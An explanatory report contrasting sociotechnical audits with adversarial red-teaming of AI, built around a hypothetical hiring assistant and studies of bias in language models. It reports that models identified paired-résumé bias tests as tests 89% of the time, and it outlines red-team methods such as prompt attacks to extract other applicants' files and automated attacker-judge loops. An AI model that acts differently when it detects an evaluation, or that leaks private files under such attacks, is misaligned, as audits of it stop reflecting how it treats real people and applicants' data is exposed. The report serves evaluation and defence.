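# Sociotechnical Audits and Adversarial Red-Teaming: Two Ways of Evaluating Deployed AI

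## What is a sociotechnical audit, and what is red-teaming?

A sociotechnical audit evaluates an AI system in use against a stated norm, covering the people and organisations around the software as well as the software. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. Regulators, companies and researchers use both to find problems in AI systems that the public already relies on or soon will. New York City, for instance, requires audits of automated hiring tools, and large AI developers red-team their models before release.

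Audits come from American civil-rights work on housing and jobs, while red-teaming comes from military war games and computer security. People in AI policy now tend to mention the two together, so a made-up case helps to distinguish them.

### A hypothetical hiring assistant

Suppose an employer that receives several thousand job applications a year buys an AI hiring assistant. The assistant ranks the applications for recruiters, who then decide whom to interview. It also answers applicants' questions in a chat window, such as whether their documents arrived or when they will hear back, and it can look up applicants' files to do so.

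It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in response. The input text is called the prompt. An applicant's question in the chat window is part of a prompt, and so is a résumé, because the model processes both. The vendor has built safeguards around the model to prevent bad outputs or limit the damage they do. These might include an instruction to discuss only the applicant's own file and a filter that blocks any reply containing someone else's address.

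The deployed system consists of the model, its safeguards, the chat window and the file database, together with the recruiters and applicants involved in its real-world use. The same model can be used in many products, and a fault may lie in one product's database permissions or one recruiting office's habits even when the model works as its developer intended.

An auditor of this system would check whether it shortlists different groups of applicants equally, while a red team would test whether a hostile applicant can make it leak other people's files.

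### From paired testers to algorithm audits

Audits for discrimination long predate AI. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to measure discrimination in their own towns. According to Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, there were no civil-rights statutes to enforce yet, so these groups could rely only on persuasion, and they needed figures to make their case. Residents often collected the data themselves, with some training from the researchers.

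The paired test became the field's defining technique. The National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) explains the basic logic. Two testers, one white and one from a minority, are matched on everything relevant to the transaction, and each makes the same inquiry. If the white testers do better across many pairs, race is the obvious explanation. According to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), fair housing groups have used the method to investigate complaints since the 1960s.

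A case from Milwaukee in the 1970s shows what paired testing can detect. Testers visited an estate agent and expressed no preference about neighbourhoods. According to PRRAC, an American civil-rights research group, the agent gave the white testers listings on the city's southside and warned them about one "changing neighborhood" where Latinos lived. The agent gave the Black tester a different book, with homes on the west side, many of them in racially integrated areas. The Black tester received a full book of homes and had no reason to complain based on that visit alone, so the steering became clear only when the visits were compared. A community association and 39 testers took the matter to HUD in 1977 and later sued four companies.

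Saltman (1979), in *Housing Discrimination*, recalled that ten years earlier competent scholars thought it impossible to measure racial discrimination directly. By 1977 HUD was spending $1 million on a nationwide audit, which Saltman described as the culmination of seven years of auditing by local volunteers. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, a review that covers four national in-person studies, explains how researchers also use such audits to test hypotheses about why discrimination happens.

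In hiring, researchers mostly replaced live testers with correspondence studies, in which they send employers invented résumés that differ only in a name or some other signal of race or sex, and count the replies. In the best-known one, which Vecchione and colleagues describe, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, and the applicants with white-sounding names received markedly more callbacks. This method let a few researchers with a fax machine run a study on a scale that in-person testing could hardly match.

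An algorithm audit examines a piece of software instead of an employer. The auditor varies the system's inputs, or studies its records, and compares the outputs with a norm. For the hypothetical hiring assistant, an auditor could submit the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the two rankings. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) dates the first published examples to about a decade earlier. In the social sciences, an audit study is always an experiment, but Vecchione and colleagues point out that people now apply "algorithmic audit" to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including those that aren't experiments.

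### The narrow and the broad sense of "sociotechnical audit"

An algorithm audit examines a system only up to its output. It doesn't cover what a recruiter does with a ranking or what an applicant does with a chatbot's advice.

In *Sociotechnical Audits* (2023), Lam, Pandit and colleagues proposed a method to close that gap. They use the narrow definition, in which a sociotechnical audit is an algorithm audit plus a user audit. The user audit is an experiment in which researchers change what the system shows its users and measure how their attitudes and behaviour shift. Their own trial did this with online advertisements. For the hiring assistant, auditors would check the rankings for bias, then give recruiters differently ordered lists and record whom they invite.

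In the broad sense, an audit also covers the organisation that operates the system and the people the system affects. Vecchione and colleagues argue for "end-to-end" audits of this kind. They cite good evidence from a review of over 100 older audit studies of racial discrimination in employment, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest stopped at the invitation to interview, but the review found substantial further discrimination after that point. An auditor who finds the assistant's shortlist fair may therefore have missed discrimination at a later stage of hiring.

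They also cite a dispute over settings. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU answered that it had used 80% because that was the default, and therefore closer to what real customers would do. Settling the dispute requires finding out how police departments actually use the software, which studying the software alone can't show.

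From here on, this report uses "sociotechnical audit" in the broad sense. In the hiring case, the narrow sense would leave out applicants, who have the most at stake, because the ranking's users are the recruiters. It would also leave out the employer's choices, such as how far down the list recruiters read and whether a rejected applicant can ask a person to look again. The two senses are not sharply separated. Lam and colleagues themselves count as sociotechnical a follow-up study of how companies changed their face-analysis products after an audit had exposed bias, although that is really a study of organisations. The broad sense also lacks the set procedure that comes with the narrow definition, so the auditor has to decide where the system ends.

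### From war games to red teams

Red-teaming has a longer history, and accounts of its origin differ. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, begin with *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, credit the US military with the term and say the red referred to the Soviet Union. Both accounts can be true, since the older colour convention would also have suited the Cold War.

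The RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US government, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet side. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes RAND's Cold War Game of the mid-1950s, which people played face to face before computer-based games took over there. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) date the US military's formal use of "red team" to as early as the 1960s. Red teams thought as the enemy would, to find weaknesses in their own side's plans before the enemy did.

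Computer security adopted the idea. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency set up red teams in the 1980s to attack classified systems and report the weaknesses. In the 1990s, specialists for hire did similar work under the name "tiger teams". NIST, the US standards institute, now defines a red team as "a group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" (quoted in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks*, 2025). Authorization matters because the same work without permission is a crime in many places.

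The meaning of red-teaming shifted again after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Within a year, over 2,000 volunteers were attacking large language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Gillespie and colleagues explain that red-teaming a generative model still concerns security, but increasingly it also means provoking the model into hateful, biased or otherwise unwanted output. Success is then harder to establish than for a security red team, which knows it has succeeded once it has copied a confidential file. When a red team gets a chatbot to write an offensive paragraph, somebody has to decide that the paragraph is offensive, and Gillespie and colleagues note that AI companies rarely discuss how they make that decision.

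Specialists disagree about what red-teaming lost when it was applied to AI. Majumdar and colleagues think the field has narrowed to hunting for flaws in finished models, when red-teaming began as a way of questioning a plan from its conception. In their version, a red team would have asked the employer whether it needed a hiring assistant at all. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) instead presents AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, and argues that the two communities should pool their skills. It cites a literature review in which no paper reported a cyber red team exploiting an AI component. Both papers say AI red teams should also consider the non-AI components around the model. With the hiring assistant, for example, applicants' files could leak because of a cunning prompt, or because a database gives the chat window access to far more than it needs.

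A red team first needs a threat model, a statement of who might cause a failure, how, and what harm would follow. For the hiring assistant, the threat might be an applicant who can use only the chat window and résumé upload and who tries to see rivals' files, which would expose their personal data. A dishonest recruiter with a staff login requires a different threat model and quite different tests. Feffer and colleagues examined six published exercises and found that broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Developers hope that a broad aim will produce varied attacks, but some testers who were short of time kept returning to whichever area yielded harmful outputs most easily.

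### A rate against an example

An auditor studies typical use and the person affected by it, while a red team acts as someone trying to cause the worst case. The findings are usually a rate from the auditor and an example from the red team.

Take the audit first, with invented numbers. Say 500 men and 400 women apply, and the assistant shortlists 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%. The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group, so for women it is

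0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75.

New York's hiring-tool law, Local Law 144, requires this calculation. American employment tests generally look for a ratio below 0.80 (Bogen, 2025, *Assessing AI*), so a result of 0.75 would prompt further questions. A single rejected woman could not have shown the disparity, just as the Black tester in Milwaukee could not have seen it alone.

The red team makes 400 attempts to extract another applicant's file and succeeds in 8. A single success is enough for a finding, and the vendor can start repairing the fault that day. The team can also report an attack success rate of 2%. This rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the failure under stated conditions.

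A failure's prevalence is how often it occurs in ordinary use, as a share of all uses. That 2% doesn't measure prevalence, so it doesn't mean that one applicant in fifty sees a stranger's file. If the employer's records contained one leak in 50,000 conversations, the prevalence would be 0.002%, a thousand times lower. Nobody can calculate one figure from the other without knowing how many real applicants attack the system and how good they are at it.

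### Scope and independence

In practice, the labels don't reliably show which of these things a tester has done. Bogen, who wrote *Assessing AI* for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit, observes that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "impact assessment" and "evaluation" interchangeably. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and included discriminatory outputs among those flaws. Under that definition, the auditor's question about the shortlist counts as red-teaming. Some security writers, however, insist that red-teaming is not an audit.

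Bogen proposes classifying each exercise along two axes instead of by name. The first is scope of inquiry, or how specific the tester's question is, which is divided into four bands.

| Scope | What the tester does | With the hypothetical hiring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Searches openly for harms, known or not | Volunteers try out the assistant and report anything that troubles them |
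| Structured | Works through a set list of harms | Reviewers check the assistant against a published catalogue of risks |
| Focused | Studies one harm by several methods | Researchers trace age bias through rankings, interviews and office policy |
| Specific | Tests one metric or requirement | An auditor computes the impact ratio for women, or a red team replays 400 fixed attacks and counts the leaks |

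Narrow questions produce results that a regulator can compare and act on, but they cannot find a harm that nobody thought to define. Open exploration can find such harms, but according to Bogen, outsiders find it hard to judge whether the search was adequate, and a company that runs its own search can avoid the topics most awkward for its product.

The second axis is independence, which depends on how much control the organisation under test has over the questions, the access and the publication of results. A vendor's own staff know the system best, but they may need permission to investigate a question or share what they find. A complete outsider can publish freely but may see very little of the system.

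Audits in the middle of this axis are the hardest to judge, and Bogen illustrates this with two outside audits that hiring companies paid for. HireVue retained an auditing firm, ORCAA, and made the report available only under a legal agreement. The report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Pymetrics worked with academics who made their contract, protocol and budget public. The company paid in advance, through a research grant to the university, and the contract barred it from editing the findings or limiting their circulation, except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest, but a reader has far more reason to trust this audit than HireVue's.

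Bogen's later talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, places two familiar practices on the grid. New York's mandatory hiring audits are highly specific and have medium to high independence, which makes them good for comparing employers but poor at spotting new forms of discrimination. The exploratory red-teaming that companies do in-house before a release is very broad and has low independence, but it happens early enough to change the product. Bogen says that which is better depends on what the evaluation is for.

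The grid sorts exercises well, but it does not by itself separate an audit from a red-team exercise. Two equally independent testers could each test the hiring assistant with one precise metric and fall in the same square, even if one measured how the assistant treats honest applicants and the other measured how well it resists a dishonest one.

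## How is a sociotechnical audit carried out?

An auditor starts by identifying the system, the people it affects and the norm it ought to meet. The auditor then picks a study design, collects data and compares how the system treats different groups. If there is a difference, the auditor looks for its cause, which may lie in the software, in the organisation that runs it or in the way people use it. The auditor then reports the findings and tests the system again once somebody has changed it. In practice auditors move back and forth between these steps, because testing a suspected cause often requires data they didn't collect the first time.

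### The system, the people and the norm

The auditor of the hypothetical hiring assistant has to describe the system precisely enough for someone else to test the same one. The description has to include the model version, the vendor's instructions to the model, the filters around it and the recruiting office that uses its rankings.

The people affected are mainly the applicants, including some who never appear in a ranking. If a woman gives up after receiving an incorrect message in the chat window that her application needs another document, an auditor who starts from the rankings will miss her.

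The norm an audit uses determines what counts as a fault. Lam and colleagues describe an audit as a way of holding an organisation to a set of policies. These policies are often legal or ethical duties, but they can also be a company's own claims about its product.

The same product can pass under one sensible norm and fail under another. One norm might require the assistant to rank identical résumés identically, regardless of the applicant's name. Another might require it to shortlist men and women at similar rates. If more of the women had taken career breaks, an assistant that marks applicants down for breaks could pass the first test and still fail the second, with the impact ratio of 0.75 from the earlier example. An auditor who chooses the norm after seeing the data can therefore also choose the verdict.

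### Collecting the data

An audit's design depends heavily on what the auditor can obtain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) sets out six ways of gathering evidence. The institute, a British research body, wrote it for social media regulators, but the methods also apply fairly well to hiring.

| Method | With the hypothetical hiring assistant | Main weakness |
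|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the ranking software and find out what it optimises | Large codebases are hard to follow, and effects are hard to see in code |
| User survey | Ask applicants and recruiters about their experience | Memory is unreliable, and answers rarely establish a cause |
| Scraping audit | Collect what the applicant website displays, automatically | A small change to the page can break the collecting program |
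| API audit | Send résumés through a programming interface the vendor provides | The interface may not offer the data the auditor needs |
| Sock-puppet audit | Run programs that pose as applicants | An invented applicant is only a stand-in for a real one |
| Crowd-sourced audit | Have real applicants record what the assistant tells them | Each product needs its own collection tool, and phones are hard to cover |

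The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that technical methods aren't enough for an inspection. Inspectors also need the organisation's written policies and interviews with its staff. The employer might promise in a policy that a person will review any rejection on request, but only its recruiters can say whether anyone has ever done so.

Auditors nearly always get only partial access. For example, a vendor may let an auditor submit résumés but keep its instructions to the model secret, while the employer holds the hiring records but has no right to inspect the model.

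### Paired inputs

The simplest design applies the paired test to software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models from eight providers this way. It used 6,006 real American job postings, mostly for entry-level office work, with four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model was given one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to inviting that candidate to a telephone interview.

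Most pairs reveal nothing about bias because both candidates get the same answer. The information is in the pairs that split. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black candidate did in 443. The gap is

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 0.0212,

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. That is slightly worse than human recruiters. An earlier field experiment with 108 of America's largest companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

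By contrast, none of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the twelve newer models with results favoured women.

An audit result therefore describes one version of a model. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap in 2026. An employer that relied on the 2023 result a year later would have been wrong about which applicants were at a disadvantage. The broader claim that the bias reversed between generations is less certain because only one of the fourteen models dates from 2023.

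Gao and colleagues also tested the models outside any vendor's product, using a short instruction they wrote themselves. A vendor's product has different instructions and usually ranks candidates against each other. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) examined how much such details matter. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering hiring, lending and emergency medical triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time.

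None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a reliable difference. In the accept-or-reject test for hiring, the gap was 0.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. Being at the top of the list raised a candidate's ranking by about a ninth of a place. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first could mistake this order effect for racial bias.

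Another problem with side-by-side tests is that models can recognize them as tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one résumé under four names, the models rated the copies equal every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked an open question about the purpose of such requests, the models identified them as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. The ties therefore don't show how a model treats real candidates, whose résumés are never identical.

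To disguise the test, the researchers mixed stronger and weaker résumés in each list and rotated the names so that every racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. No single list then looked like an audit, and the models' responses suggested one unprompted only 2% of the time. The auditor finds the effect of the names by averaging over many lists.

They also nearly made the basic mistake that paired testing exists to prevent, even though they were looking for it. When they reworded the instructions, Black names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points. But the Black and White names in that subset were on different applications, and the ones with Black names were weaker. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

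The two audits don't necessarily conflict. They used different résumés and prompts, and Vohra and Ravikiran pooled results from five models, while Gao and colleagues reported each model separately. But a vendor could honestly cite either audit, so an employer has good reason to want a test of the product it bought.

### Outcome records

Auditors can use paired inputs, which differ only in a name, to find out whether the name changes a decision. They need records of what happened to real people to judge whether the decision was right for the person concerned.

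The classic example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. American hospitals used a commercial risk score to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex health needs. The researchers obtained one large teaching hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, including their scores, medical costs and illnesses. A score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for the programme.

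The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. They estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of automatically referred patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

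The cause was the choice to have the software predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

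An auditor who judged the software by how accurately it predicted costs would have passed it. The software would also have passed a paired test that changed only the patient's race, because race wasn't one of the inputs. The researchers could see the fault only when they compared the scores with a separate measure of health.

A similar fault could easily exist in the hiring assistant. If the vendor trained it to predict whom recruiters had hired in the past, it could be very accurate while only repeating their preferences. Checking it against job performance would be better, but an employer has no performance records for the people it turned away, whereas the hospital had health records for patients whether or not they entered the programme.

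### Name swaps in real conversations

People ask a general chatbot for bedtime stories, business plans and much else, so invented job applications cover very little of its use. In 2024 OpenAI published a study that started from real ChatGPT conversations instead. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and the company wanted to know whether the name alone affected the answers. Its researchers reran users' requests under different names and compared the responses. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, the study covered six language models and 66 tasks, with names associated with two genders and four races or ethnicities.

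To protect users' privacy, the study used a second language model to compare the responses and judge whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype. Human raters agreed with its judgments on gender more than 90% of the time, but less often on race and ethnicity. In one published example, a user asked for simple projects for "ECE". The chatbot suggested early childhood education projects when the user had a woman's name and electrical and computer engineering projects when the user had a man's name.

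OpenAI found harmful stereotypes in about one in a thousand cases overall, rising to about one in a hundred for older models on some kinds of task. Because the requests came from ordinary use, these rates give a better estimate of how often these stereotypes occur in practice than an invented test set can.

The study covers only bias that a name triggers. OpenAI acknowledges that many users never share their name, and that other information about a person probably affects the answers too. The study also dealt mainly with English text and common American names. No outsider could have carried it out, because only OpenAI has the conversations.

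OpenAI has since repeated the test in a different form. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a set of over 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had often given biased answers. The new test compares only male and female names. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in typical use. By that measure, GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as its two predecessors, or slightly better.

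Dividing by ten is questionable because the prompts are ones that an older model failed on. A newer model may fail on different prompts, so the factor may no longer hold. The fixed set is useful for comparing one release with the next, and OpenAI used the evaluation again for GPT-5.6. The 2024 design was better for estimating the rate in ordinary use.

### An experiment on users

Unlike a name swap, which examines only the chatbot's response, a user audit examines what people do next. Lam and colleagues ran a user audit to test the advertising industry's claim that targeted ads work better because they suit the person who sees them.

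Participants installed a browser extension, which for the first week only recorded the advertisements each person received. The researchers then paired participants at random, and for the second week the extension replaced each person's advertisements with ones meant for their partner. Every replacement was a real advertisement that an advertising system had chosen for somebody, so the swap removed only the match between the advertisement and the viewer. Of the 402 people who set up the extension, 244 finished both weeks. The study collected 537,945 advertisements.

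Participants rated their interest in their own advertisements at 3.89 on a seven-point scale, and in those swapped in from their partner at 2.74. They also felt that the swapped advertisements represented them less well. These ratings seem to support targeting, but interest in the partner's advertisements was about 17% higher after the second week than before it, while interest in the participants' own had fallen by 1.6%.

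That rise weakens the case for targeting, because the first comparison was uneven. People had been seeing their own kind of advertisement for years, while their partner's were new to them. If one week of exposure narrows the gap, some of the original advantage came from familiarity rather than a good match. An advertiser can create familiarity by showing anyone the same thing repeatedly, without collecting personal data.

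The evidence for this second finding is weaker than for the first. In the study's overall statistical model, the change of week had a significant effect only on whether people recognised advertisements, so the evidence for a rise in interest comes from follow-up comparisons. No group kept its own advertisements for both weeks, so it is unclear whether ratings would have drifted anyway. But participants still saw their usual advertisements on their phones, which Lam and colleagues think made the effect look smaller than it was. Even after the week of exposure, people preferred their own advertisements.

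Interest fell more among women (1.34 points) than among men (0.93), so simply abolishing targeting might make advertising worse for some groups than for others.

Researchers can't always run an experiment like this. Lam and colleagues give the example of journalists who audited a risk score that American courts used in bail and sentencing decisions. The journalists could not have randomly assigned judges different algorithms, because defendants might have gone to prison as a result. An experiment on recruiters could affect who gets hired, which is a milder risk. An auditor could avoid it by giving recruiters altered rankings of past applications, but they may take more care when they know that nothing depends on the outcome.

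### A case study of a public agency

Some questions only make sense for a whole organisation, such as why it wanted the software and who could have stopped it. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) investigated one such case in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, published by *MIT Technology Review* with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Amsterdam had built a model, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications that might contain fraud or errors, and the city gave the journalists unusually good access to the system and its results.

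Amsterdam had tried hard to make Smart Check fair. The model considered 15 characteristics of an applicant, leaving out gender, nationality and age. The city consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias before using it. The tests showed that the first version, trained on about 3,400 earlier investigations, wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers gave different weights to the cases in the training data, and the disparity shrank.

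In 2023 the city tested the corrected model on live applications for three months. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. After the trial, Amsterdam abandoned the project.

A test before launch had found a real bias, and the repair had worked on the old data. Only the live trial revealed the new bias. One likely cause is that caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the old investigations were not a random sample of applicants.

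The case study also includes an objection that would not have shown up in any bias test. A council representing benefit recipients opposed the project altogether, and a fairer model would not have satisfied members who objected to the city treating applicants as suspects. One city's experience can't show how often such projects fail elsewhere, but it does show that auditors should talk to the people a system assesses or to their representatives.

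### Finding the cause

Measuring a disparity doesn't show what caused it, so the auditor has to narrow down the possible causes by changing one thing at a time or following one decision through the organisation.

In the invented example of the hiring assistant with an impact ratio of 0.75, the assistant shortlisted 100 of 500 men and 60 of 400 women. The auditor puts men's names on the women's applications and runs them again. The assistant shortlists 61, so the names explain almost none of the difference. Next the auditor removes the employment dates from everyone's résumé. This time the assistant shortlists 98 men and 76 women, rates of 19.6% and 19%. The ratio rises to 0.97, so the dates account for nearly all of the difference.

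The auditor finds the rest of the cause in the assistant's instructions, where the employer asks for "continuous employment", a phrase a manager copied from an old job description years ago. The software is following those instructions, so asking the vendor for a less biased model would be pointless. The employer has to decide whether continuous employment matters for the job, and probably delete the phrase.

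If the instructions had been harmless, the auditor might have looked instead at how recruiters used the rankings. Recruiters who read only the first page of a ranking can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in interviews. An auditor would find this by comparing rankings with interview invitations or by watching recruiters work.

The cause was clearest in the hospital study, where the researchers had the scores, costs and health records together. They could also train new models on the same data to predict illness instead of cost, and check that the result changed. Gao and colleagues could see only a model's answers, so they can only guess that the reversal since 2023 comes from changes in how developers train models to behave.

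### Reporting and testing again

A useful report gives the version and date, the norm, the exact inputs and the conditions of access, so that someone else can repeat the test. It should also list the comparisons that found nothing, because an auditor who tries forty comparisons and publishes only the two striking ones is likely to mislead. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test before collecting data, kept later additions separate and released their prompts and raw responses.

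The best-known evidence that audit reports lead companies to fix their products comes from face analysis. In 2018 an audit called *Gender Shades* tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Every product was wrong less than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but the worst was wrong almost 35% of the time for darker-skinned women. The auditors shared the results with the companies before publishing them, much as security researchers warn a company about a flaw.

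Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the products again on the same photographs. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%.

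The comparison suggests that being named in public made a difference, since an improvement across the whole industry should have helped Amazon and Kairos as well. But it isn't proof, because nobody had measured those two companies in the first round, and they may have been improving from an even worse start. The three named companies also knew which photographs the auditors would use. And people may still object to a more accurate product, for instance when the police use it.

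Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker of the health-risk score, which confirmed the bias using its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, and it reduced the measured disparity by 84%. The test showed that a fix was available, but it did not measure how many hospitals adopted it.

Other companies have acted only under legal pressure. According to Lam and colleagues, audits showed that Facebook's tools let advertisers discriminate in housing and job advertisements, and HUD took the company to court. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled with the US Justice Department and agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements. It's hard to separate the audits' effect from the lawsuit's, but the government would have had a weaker case without published evidence.

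Audits can change products, at least when the auditor publishes a specific fault and the company can fix it without giving up much. The evidence comes from a few prominent cases, and companies that ignored an audit are less likely to appear in a study. Fixes can also go wrong. Amsterdam's correction produced a new bias, and the language models that now favour Black or female candidates are as far from equal treatment as a model with an equally large bias the other way.

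That is why the second test should cover more than the original fault. It should include the groups that did well the first time and some new cases that the developer hasn't seen. The employer also needs to repeat the audit whenever the vendor updates the model. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch. A hiring assistant can change in the same way, under the same name and without the employer doing anything, so the employer needs to know when updates happen.

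## How is a red-team exercise carried out?

A red team first decides whose attack it will imitate and which version of the system it will attack. The organisers choose the testers, give them instructions and isolate the test so that it can't harm anyone outside it. The testers then attack the system, and somebody grades the results and ranks the failures by severity. The developer or operator repairs what it can, and the team attacks again.

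Feffer and colleagues turned most of these steps into a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Some of the questions are easy to skip, such as how much risk is acceptable and who has to make the repairs. There are no standard rules for reporting. Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises, and the organisers of only three published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found.

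### Choosing the threat and the system

Feffer and colleagues ask whether the testers have the same resources as the adversary in the threat model. An applicant attacking the hiring assistant to see rivals' files might spend an evening on it, while a gang that sells personal data might spend months. A team with one afternoon can imitate the applicant fairly well but not the gang.

The team could attack the model alone, the model with the vendor's safeguards, or the whole assistant connected to a copy of the employer's database. The choice affects which faults the team can find. A filter might stop an attack that works on the model alone, while a test of the model alone would miss loose database permissions. Developers sometimes give experts a version without safeguards. This makes weaknesses in the model easier to find, but the resulting attack success rate doesn't apply to the product on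 sale.

The organisers have to tell the testers what counts as a success, what is off limits and when to stop. The wording of these instructions can change what the testers find.

### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of team, made up of chosen experts, large crowds or other language models.

Experts usually get more time and fewer restrictions, so they can pursue a difficult attack. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Gillespie and colleagues, most came from cybersecurity or "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. A small group like this tends to look for problems its members already know. Companies also use their own employees, who understand the system well but may be unable to refuse the work or discuss their concerns in public.

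Using a crowd of testers adds variety. In 2022 Anthropic hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". It later released 38,961 of their attacks so that others could use them to test their own models. The crowdworkers also assessed the model's responses, so they helped decide whether their own attacks had succeeded.

The size of that collection is a poor guide to the range of risks it covers, because these crowdworkers were among the hurried testers who kept returning to easy targets. Feffer and colleagues warn that risks that take more effort to trigger may go completely untested. A crowd attacking the hiring assistant could collect hundreds of rude replies without anyone trying the résumé upload.

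Automated red-teaming uses a loop. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target system responds, and a judge model grades the response. The attacker model uses the response and the grade to write its next prompt, and the loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe one version that keeps refining a single prompt and another that tries several variations at once and drops the weakest. They work for Dreadnode, a company that makes red-teaming software, and claim that their tool cuts weeks of work to hours. Even if that is optimistic, testers can rerun thousands of automated attacks whenever the vendor updates the model, which would be too expensive with human experts.

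Testers themselves are less enthusiastic about the automated tools available to them. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the existing ones, which interviewees called inaccurate or badly suited to their work. Some still used AI for part of the job. One tester who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation had ChatGPT rewrite a few good examples in many different ways, and his team adopted the method.

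### How a judge's errors enter the result

A judge model can miss a real failure or report a harmless response as one. Suppose an automated team sends the hiring assistant 10,000 prompts, and the assistant really leaks a file in 100 cases, or 1%. The judge recognises 90% of the leaks but also mistakes 2% of the harmless responses for leaks. The number it reports is

(0.90 × 100) + (0.02 × 9,900) = 90 + 198 = 288.

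The attack success rate now appears to be 2.88%, almost three times the true figure, and more than two thirds of the reported leaks are false alarms. This happens even with a fairly good judge because harmless responses far outnumber leaks.

If people grade a sample of the responses by hand, the team can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the result:

(0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01.

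The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the full test as in the sample. The rates may differ in a loop, because the attacker model adapts its attacks to whatever the judge rewards. It might learn to make the assistant invent a convincing address for an applicant who doesn't exist. The judge would count this as a leak, although nobody's data had left the database. If the judge misses a real leak, the attacker model may abandon an approach that was working.

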